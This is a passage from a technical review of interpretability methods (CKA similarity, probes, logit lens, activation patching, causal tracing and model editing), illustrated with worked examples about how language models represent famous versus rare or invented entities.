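A small example shows how CKA can mislead someone who is studying famous and rare entities. Take four people, two famous followed by two rare. Layer A has one unit, which registers only fame: *a* = (1, 1, −1, −1). Layer B also has one unit, which distinguishes the two people within each group but ignores fame: *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1). Layer C has two units and holds both kinds of information, with 3*a* in the first column and *b* in the second:

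$$C=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\-3&1\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

All the columns already have a mean of zero. To compare A with C, multiply *a* with each column of C. The results are 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the numerator is 12² + 0² = 144. For the denominator, *a* multiplied with itself gives 4. Multiplying C's columns with each other gives

$$C^{\top}C=\begin{pmatrix}36&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lVert C^{\top}C\rVert_F=\sqrt{36^2+4^2}\approx 36.22$$

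The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,C)=\frac{144}{4\times 36.22}\approx 0.99$$

For B and C, the products are 0 and 4, so the numerator is 16 and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(B,C)=\frac{16}{4\times 36.22}\approx 0.11$$

Layer C contains *b* exactly, as one of its columns, yet the similarity score between B and C is very low. A researcher who found such a drop between an early layer and a late one might conclude that the network had discarded the information about each person's identity and kept only the information about fame.

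The cause is that CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting the formula in terms of each layer's main directions of variation. In C, those directions have strengths of 36 and 4, and the two scores are just 36/36.22 and 4/36.22. If the fame column were *sa* instead of 3*a*, the score for B and C would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^4}}$$

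which is 0.71 when fame and identity are equally strong, 0.24 when *s* is 2 and 0.01 when *s* is 10.

Subtracting each group's mean from its members fixes the problem in this example. The famous pair in layer C average (3, 0) and the rare pair (−3, 0). After subtraction, the first column is all zeros, the second is still *b*, and CKA(B,C) is 1. Layer A becomes all zeros and no longer has a score, which is appropriate because it encoded only fame. The correction is less complete with real data, because popularity is a matter of degree and famous entities may differ from rare ones in more than their average. Researchers can subtract a trend fitted to the logarithm of popularity instead of two group means, and should report the scores with and without the correction.

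The other methods give very different answers for the same two layers:

| Method | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by rescaling the whole layer | Unchanged by any invertible linear transformation | Score for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | yes | yes | no | −0.44 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | 1 |
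| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.11 |

CCA finds *b* in layer C because it can give the fame column zero weight. SVCCA finds it only if identity accounts for enough of the variance. With 10*a* in place of 3*a*, fame would account for just over 99% of the variance, and SVCCA would discard identity before comparing the layers. RSA gives a negative score because the two famous people are far apart in B but relatively close in C.

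Ordinary linear regression is useful here because its result depends on which layer is used to predict the other. Predicting B from C explains all of B's variance, which shows that C still contains what B held. Predicting C from B explains only 10% of C's variance. But regression from a wide layer fits any small set of entities perfectly, just as CCA does, so the researcher has to test it on entities left out of the fit.

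### Similar early layers across datasets

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to neural network research and compared it with other methods. They trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA methods. But in transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every method did reasonably well.

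They then compared networks trained on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the similarity came from learning and not only from the shared design. This result is one reason people expect early layers to be general and later ones specific.

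It supports that expectation only for most of the processing in these networks. The classes were kinds of thing, such as animals and vehicles, not individuals. CKA also gives more weight to directions with higher variance, so a few units in an early layer could respond to one particular picture without noticeably lowering the score. The unit for "LeBron James" described earlier outputs zero for every other name, so it would contribute almost nothing to a comparison over a thousand names.

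### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also score as similar because the inputs already resemble one another. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, and almost any first layer, trained or not, will give them similar activations. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of several image networks on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 between two random networks, each made by adding strong noise to every weight of the same original network. It was only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar pictures, although those two should have had much more in common.

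Their correction uses a table *K*₀ of similarities between the raw inputs. For each layer's table *K*, they find the multiple of *K*₀ that fits it best and subtract it:

$$K' = K-\hat{\alpha}K_0$$

They then compute CKA on what remains, after removing any negative eigenvalues so that the formula still applies. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and to 0.72 for the related pair, which restored the expected order.

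In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared one network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how often the similarity clearly exceeded that of random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected 24% of the related pairs and corrected CKA detected 50%. For RSA, the figures were 2% and 25%. The improvement came from the early blocks, and from about the fifth block onwards neither version detected more than a few pairs. The correction helped CKA less when the researchers made the random networks by shuffling the trained weights instead of adding noise. Ordinary CKA then detected 41% of the pairs and corrected CKA detected 51%.

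The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the same task in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model when its language was more like English. The rank correlation with a separate measure of language similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA. The change from negative to positive is notable, although four languages are too few to put much trust in the exact figures.

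Names also share inputs. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Johnson" have a token in common, so their representations will be similar in the first layers of any language model. To correct for this, one can compute *K*₀ from the letters or token identities alone and subtract it. Computing *K*₀ from the tokens' starting vectors could remove some memorised information too, because a surname's starting vector may already hold information about a famous bearer.

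### Small and unequal samples

With too few entities, CKA is high even for unrelated layers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for random data. When two layers have the same width *P* and the comparison uses *N* entities, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

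With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the chance level is 0.98 for 84 names and would still be 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it is seldom negligible.

Comparing groups of unequal size is especially risky. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 famous names but only 100 rare ones, and the layers have 1,536 units. The formula gives a chance level of 0.61 for the famous names and 0.94 for the rare ones. The layers would seem more similar for the rare names only because there are fewer of them. The groups therefore need to be the same size, so the researcher can draw many random subsets of 100 famous names.

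Murphy and colleagues also show that this bias can produce a convincing curve across layers. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, and it rose in the same way after the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. A corrected version of CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For the correctly matched data, it showed slight positive alignment with functional MRI and none with magnetoencephalography.

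The corrected version leaves out each entity's comparison with itself, which is always large and inflates the score. Let *K* and *L* be the two layers' tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, *n* the number of entities, and **1** a column of ones. The corrected numerator is

$$S(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}KL\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

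and the score is *S*(*K*,*L*) divided by the square root of *S*(*K*,*K*) times *S*(*L*,*L*). It ranges from −1 to 1. Applied to layers B and C above, it gives −0.41, so it does nothing to uncover identity behind a strong fame direction. The two problems need separate remedies.

Some error remains even then, because CKA is a ratio and, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*, no estimator of it can be entirely free of bias. They study the corresponding distance, *S*(*K*,*K*) + *S*(*L*,*L*) − 2*S*(*K*,*L*), which does have an unbiased estimator when one also corrects for the sampling of units. However, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, so two layers would come out as different even if the vectors only grew longer with depth. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their distance is better than CKA, and they recommend using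 several measures together.

Sampling of units matters most for brain recordings, which capture only a few of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that, with so few neurons, the usual corrected CKA can be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned systems. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, so the main limit is the number of entities. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) settled on 10,000 images for linear CKA and 30,000 for a version that emphasises small distances. Few tests of famous and rare names include close to that many names.

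### Shuffling to find the chance level

Instead of relying on a formula, researchers can measure the chance level by shuffling. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a procedure that works for any similarity score. They keep one layer as it is, shuffle the rows of the other so that the entities no longer match, and compute the score again, 200 times in their experiments. If τ is the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

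$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.4, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Shuffling also corrects for the bias introduced by choosing the best match from many pairs of layers. Researchers often report only the best match, and networks with more layers have more chances of a high score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 60-layer one, for example, gives 1,920 pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the best match, and repeat this with new shuffles. They then compare the best match from the original data with the best matches from the shuffled data.

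Earlier work had found that vision and language models represent the world more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and found that calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. More capable language models were therefore more similar to vision models in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between items.

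A neighbour score can still be unreliable for comparisons of fame. In the four-person example, each person's nearest neighbour is in the other fame group in layer B but in the same group in layer C, so the two layers share no neighbours. With many people in each group, the score would be somewhat higher, because shifting the whole famous group does not change who is closest to whom within it.

Gröger and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the items are interchangeable, and they warn that grouped items need restricted shuffles. Famous and rare names form two such groups. If a researcher shuffles all the names together, two layers that share nothing except the split between famous and rare will still score above chance. Shuffling the famous names and the rare names separately tests whether the layers agree on anything else. In a larger version of layers B and C, a score of 0.11 could be far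 above chance by this test.

### Outliers, vector length and tokens

Moving one group of points relative to the rest can make CKA collapse. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations *X* with a copy in which they had shifted some of the points by a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the score approaches

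$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved points}\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length of all points}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

where ρ is the proportion of points that stayed in place and *d* is the effective number of dimensions that *X* occupies. The shift can leave a classifier's ability to separate the two groups completely intact.

Layers B and C are an example of this. Apart from centring, C is B with the famous pair moved six units along a new direction. The rare pair's mean in B is zero, so the formula gives a limit of zero. This agrees with the fall towards 0.01 as the fame direction grows stronger.

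A single extreme entity can have the same effect. If it lies far from the others in only one of the two layers, the score drops close to zero even if the layers are otherwise identical. CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one entity away is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. The entity then counts as the only unmoved point, and ρ/(1−ρ) is roughly one divided by the number of entities. An entity that is extreme in both layers raises the score instead. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced the high similarity among the later layers of large image networks to a few such inputs. Leaving out one entity at a time and recomputing the score would reveal such an entity.

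A similar problem arises when one dimension of the residual stream varies far more than the rest, because CKA then mostly measures whether the two layers match on that dimension. Dividing each column by its standard deviation only partly fixes this. In layer C, it would turn 3*a* into *a* and raise CKA(B,C) from 0.11 to 0.71 rather than 1. It also gives columns of pure noise the same weight as informative ones.

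The length of a name's vector may vary with how often the name occurred in training. CKA is unaffected by a change of scale only if the change applies equally to the whole layer. Suppose a later layer is identical to B except that the famous people's vectors are three times as long, which gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Its similarity to B is 8²/(4 × 20) = 0.8, although no vector has changed direction. Scaling every vector to the same length before centring removes this effect. The original lengths are worth reporting separately because they may themselves signal familiarity.

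Token counts can create a false difference because less common names often split into more tokens. At the last token of a long name, an early layer's representation may not yet combine all the tokens, a problem that single-token names don't have. Averaging over a name's tokens does not solve this, because the average of many different vectors tends to be shorter than the average of two. If token count affects the representations in both layers, that shared effect alone will make the layers score as similar. Researchers can control for token count by comparing only names with the same number of tokens, or by matching the groups on token count and shuffling only among names of equal length. Other [surface cues that go with fame](#) need the same kind of control.

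### Reading a similarity curve

Suppose a researcher computes the similarity between each layer and the final one, separately for famous and rare names. The two groups match in size and token counts, and the scores are corrected for sample size. The two similarity curves match until layer 12, then diverge by more than they do when the researcher assigns the names to groups at random. This would be good evidence that, from about layer 12 onwards, the network arranges famous and rare names differently.

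A CKA score between two layers does not show what information the network has gained or lost between them. Layers B and C score 0.11 although C has lost nothing, and A and C score 0.99 although the two famous people cannot be told apart in A. Davari and colleagues describe similarly misleading high scores in real networks, where removing directions with little variance from a layer can barely affect CKA and yet make a classifier trained on that layer much less accurate. They also substantially raised and lowered CKA values while the network's behaviour stayed nearly the same. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) cites such doubts and proposes another measure, whereas Lu and colleagues' survey still describes CKA as robust across architectures and tasks.

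A flat stretch of the curve is ambiguous too. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers will usually be similar whatever they do. Kornblith and colleagues saw this in image networks with the same kind of connection, where activations taken after each addition resembled one another but those inside the blocks did not. In another network, made eight times deeper than normal, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The similarity scores alone could not show whether the later layers were adding little, so they trained a classifier on each layer. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which indicated that they were.

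The curve also doesn't distinguish perceptual from memorised processing. Two early layers may have similar representations because both apply the same general computation to every name, or because the first retrieves a stored association and the second preserves it.

Similarity scores are more informative about memory when the researcher varies whether a network was trained on a particular person. One could compare the same layer in networks trained with and without that person's documents, and use another pair trained on identical data to measure how much the score varies by chance. An overall score could miss the effect, because with 84 names, one person is involved in only 83 of the 3,486 pairs, or about 2%. It is more direct to measure how that person's distances to the other 83 have changed.

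## Probes and interventions: what a layer holds and what the network uses

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to predict some property of the input. To probe a language model for familiarity, the researcher might run it on 200 famous and 200 invented names and save the vector **x** at the last token of each name, at every layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector and converts it into a probability:

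$$P(\text{famous})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)}}$$

The researcher fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* on some of the names, measures the probe's accuracy on the others, and repeats this with a new probe for each layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Each point on the resulting curve shows how well a weighted sum, fitted on this many names, separates the two groups at that layer. If accuracy rises from layer 4 to layer 8, the groups have become easier to separate with a weighted sum. The network may have added information between those layers or only rearranged information it already had.

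### The first layer at which a probe succeeds

The first layer where a probe detects a famous name depends on the method and on what counts as success, so it doesn't establish where the network recognises the name. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of detecting whether a question to a 26-layer version of Gemma 2 was about a real or an invented entity. The length of the name's input vector gave the right answer 83% of the time, and a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5. If 80% accuracy counted as success, recognition would be placed at the input, before the first layer has computed anything.

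A probe's capacity also affects what it can detect. Suppose a layer represents each full name with two numbers. The first is 1 for "Michael" and −1 for "Serena", and the second is 1 for "Jordan" and −1 for "Williams". Michael Jordan is then (1, 1) and Serena Williams is (−1, −1), while the invented Michael Williams and Serena Jordan are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can separate the famous pair from the invented one. For any weights, the scores of each pair add up to 2*b*, where *b* is the probe's bias, so the famous names cannot both score higher than the invented ones. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them because it can combine the first name and surname itself. It would succeed even at a layer where the network had not yet combined the names, but only because it had learned from the researcher's labels which combinations are famous.

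The amount of training data has a similar effect. A linear probe on a wide layer can fit almost any labelling of a small set of names, so only its accuracy on new names counts. With more training examples, the probe can pick up weaker signals in new names, so it may first succeed at an earlier layer.

### Controls for what the probe learns

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random part of speech for all its occurrences. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

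| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which lets a probe look up each word's usual part of speech. A linear probe also predicts parts of speech from the untrained layers with 96.3% accuracy, even though those layers cannot be using parts of speech for anything.

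*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for real language tasks because the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe reached 74% on random labels, although its other experiments suggested that this probe was the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, a score that also counts the probe's complexity.

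For tests of familiarity, a simpler safeguard is to put no entity in both the training set and the test set. Hewitt and Liang point out that a memorising probe can beat chance only on test words it saw in training. If each name appears in ten sentences and the researcher splits the sentences at random, most names end up in both sets, and the probe can memorise which ones are famous. Splitting by person, and keeping each person's alternative names together, prevents memorisation by the probe, though not by the network.

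High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes familiarity, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the probed property. A probe that detected famous names only by their length would also be selective, because random labels have no connection with name length.

A stricter control shuffles the labels but preserves such a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained to predict whether copying an internal state into another run would succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For the control probes, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept position equally useful. They scored the probes by AUROC,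 the chance that a random success ranks above a random failure. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A study of names could use the same control by shuffling labels only among names with the same number of tokens.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers often report the layer where the probe does best, which raises the score expected by chance. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and guesses on 40 test names. It gets at least 26 right, or 65%, with a probability of about 0.04. If the guesses at 32 layers were independent, the probability that at least one layer did this well would be

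$$1-(1-0.0403)^{32}\approx 0.73$$

and the best layer would score 66% on average. Neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of their content, so the inflation is usually smaller. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the probability would be 0.28.

A permutation test avoids having to guess how many independent layers there are. Like Gröger and colleagues' procedure for similarity scores, it applies the same shuffle to every layer and records the best score each time. Here the researcher shuffles the labels "famous" and "invented" among the people and trains new probes on the shuffled labels. If *k* of *n* shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, then

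$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 60 such shuffles out of 999, *p* is 0.061. The test has to repeat any other choice the researcher made after seeing the results, such as how strongly to restrict the probe's weights.

A significant result means that some layer separates the groups, but not that layer 14 does so better than layer 12. To check whether it does, the researcher can resample the people many times and count how often each layer separates the groups best.

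### Reading layers through the output vocabulary

The *logit lens* reads a layer without training a classifier. As its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*, as the next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer *l*:

$$\mathbf z^{(l)}=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\mathbf x^{(l)}\big)$$

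Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before the output matrix. If "Akron" already ranks first at layer 20 after the prompt "LeBron James was born in", the later layers have little left to change in the prediction.

The logit lens is much less reliable in early layers because training fitted the output matrix to the last layer. An early layer may hold information in directions that barely affect the matrix's output, and later layers may then convert it. The lens can therefore return meaningless words at a layer where a probe works well. In Galeone and colleagues' comparison, the probe separated real from invented entities perfectly at layer 5, while uncertainty among the lens's top five tokens separated them with an AUROC of 0.913 at layer 25.

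The lens also shows only candidates for the next token. After a person's name these may be words like "was" or "said", which reveal little about whether the model has identified the person. Researchers can train a separate translation from each layer to the vocabulary, but this is also a probe and needs the same controls.

### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* changes a network's activations to see what they cause, whereas probes and the logit lens only observe the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. While running it on the Colosseum prompt, she replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one and lets the later layers run as normal.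 If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carried information about the landmark.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the shift with the difference *D* between the logits of the two answers:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

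The clean run uses the original prompt and the corrupted run uses the altered one. If *D* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half the difference.

Patching finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. Replacing LeBron James with Michael Jordan tests what distinguishes two famous players, while replacing him with the invented Wilson Brown changes both familiarity and identity. The names should also have the same number of tokens, or the token positions in the two prompts will not correspond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches between intact and corrupted prompts, excludes pairs of unequal length for this reason.

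Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original ones were *necessary*. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. The unit for "LeBron James" described earlier depends on an attention head that copies "LeBron" to the next position, and on the token "James" at that position. If both words are missing from the corrupted prompt, restoring the unit's output restores recognition, but restoring only the head's output does not. In a clean run, corrupting either the head or the unit prevents recognition.

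The pattern reverses if two units can each do the job alone. Restoring either unit is enough, and corrupting only one does no harm. Some components also become active only when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so corrupting an important component may reveal only about 30% of what it normally contributes.

Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 restores everything earlier layers wrote at that position. A strong effect therefore shows that the information had arrived by layer 15 and that later layers could still use it, but any earlier layer could have produced it. Patching also doesn't distinguish perceptual from memorised recognition, since the head that copies "LeBron" might do the same with every first name.

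### Causal tracing and the choice of position

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called *causal tracing* to look for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6.

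The last layers at the end of the prompt also showed a strong effect, and attention mattered more there. A researcher who patched only that position would conclude that the fact appears late, while one who patched only the end of the name would find it much earlier. Both observations fit a model that gathers information at the name and later moves it to where the answer begins. Patching the first token of a long name would miss much of this, because attention only reaches backwards and the first token can't take in the rest of the name.

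The type of corruption also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda traced facts in the same model both by adding noise and by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped names the peak was hardly noticeable. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect noise puts the model into a state unlike any it reaches with normal text, though they do not claim the peak is an illusion. They also followed the common practice of restoring five neighbouring layers at once, which produces sharper peaks than restoring each layer separately and adding the effects.

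Even rewording the prompt can change the layer where the tracing effect peaks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The paper gives only a few examples, but they are evidence against treating one traced layer as the place where a fact is stored.

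### Where facts appear and where edits work

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. If editing succeeds at the layers that tracing identifies, that seems to confirm that the facts are stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how far restoring a layer brought back the right answer and how well an edit at that layer produced a false one. At layer 6, the default place for edits, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero.

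They also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how easily the edits worked. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was slightly more useful when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy name, which is the task most like tracing.

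Hase and colleagues think tracing still has some value because it shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation of how an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but is 0 for both. Now copy the Eiffel Tower's value into the Colosseum run only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The values along that direction differ by √2, so the patched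 activation is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1 and changes the answer, although this layer played no part in distinguishing the landmarks in the normal runs. The patch has activated a pathway that the network did not use in those runs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. Researchers who patch one direction should therefore patch the whole component as well, and be suspicious if the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also showed that ROME edits are roughly equivalent to interventions along a single direction.

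Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in a language model, then optimised an edit to those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. This worked about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model, but edits to 16 random heads often worked equally well. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the model-wide adjustment, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. A simpler edit had worked much better at the probe-selected heads than at random ones, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that truthfulness is located there.

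Tracing and editing results sometimes agree better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the effects of tracing and editing had a correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. These correlations are across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts within each layer, so even 0.98 does not mean that tracing can be used to find the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

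A claim that recognition "happens at" layer 12 could mean that a probe first succeeds there, that restoring that layer has the largest effect, or that an edit works best there. These may be different layers. Finding where the computation takes place requires blocking particular layers while restoring others. Meng and colleagues did this by restoring the name's activation at an early layer while keeping the later MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. The restored activation lost its effect, so that effect depended on the later MLPs. This suggests that a range of middle layers contributes, but it does not single out one of them.

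### Directions that detect but do not control

Galeone and colleagues asked whether the signal that distinguishes invented entities also controls whether Gemma 2 refuses to answer. To find the detection signal, they used 50 questions about invented entities, such as one about the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. They computed one detection direction as the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They built another from the output matrix by averaging the vectors for cautious openings like "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones like "The". They built the refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average for words like "Yes" from the average for words like "cannot".

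The detection and refusal directions from the output matrix were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.12), as were the direction from activations and the refusal direction (cosine −0.06). The direction from activations separated the groups perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model invent more answers. A direction that a probe can read easily can therefore be a poor means of changing behaviour.

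But the title *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* overstates the result. Adding the detection direction from the output matrix reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions. Detection may also have been too easy, because many of the invented names look invented. The 83% accuracy from input vectors alone suggests that part of the signal comes from the names' tokens. The researchers reply that an attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, but obscure names may contain rarer tokens too.

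The cosine of 0.12 depends heavily on which words were chosen. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favour of detection but against refusal. If all the word vectors were the same length and at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The researchers used the same word lists for four models and found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20, which they interpret as a consistent property of language models. The shared words could explain much of that consistency.

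The researchers then rotated the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But the researchers did not test the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The rotation may therefore have contributed little to the increases.

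Galeone and colleagues reject the cosine as a predictor of behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 but refused every question about an invented entity. In Gemma 2, removing the detection direction from the activations hardly changed the next-word prediction for Norlandia, so the model does not seem to need that direction for this prediction. It could still use the same information in another form, since the two detection directions are nearly orthogonal but both separate real from invented entities.

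## Memorisation and where in a network it sits

Late layers are commonly thought to memorise, and early layers to do general processing. Researchers have tested this by making networks memorise something and then looking for the layers responsible. Their results conflict, partly because they use "memorisation" to mean at least three different things.

A network can fit one odd training example, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", or reproduce a passage of text word for word. It can also store a fact that appeared in many forms in its training data, such as that Paris is the capital of France. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) places such facts between memorisation and generalisation, because a fact is specific information but does not depend on any particular wording.

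Recognising a famous entity is most like storing a fact. LeBron James appears in thousands of articles and photographs, and a network that recognises him must connect inputs that may have little else in common. But most attempts to locate memorisation have used unusual examples or text memorised word for word, and a careless test can fail to distinguish memorising either of these from recognising an entity.

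### Scoring one example

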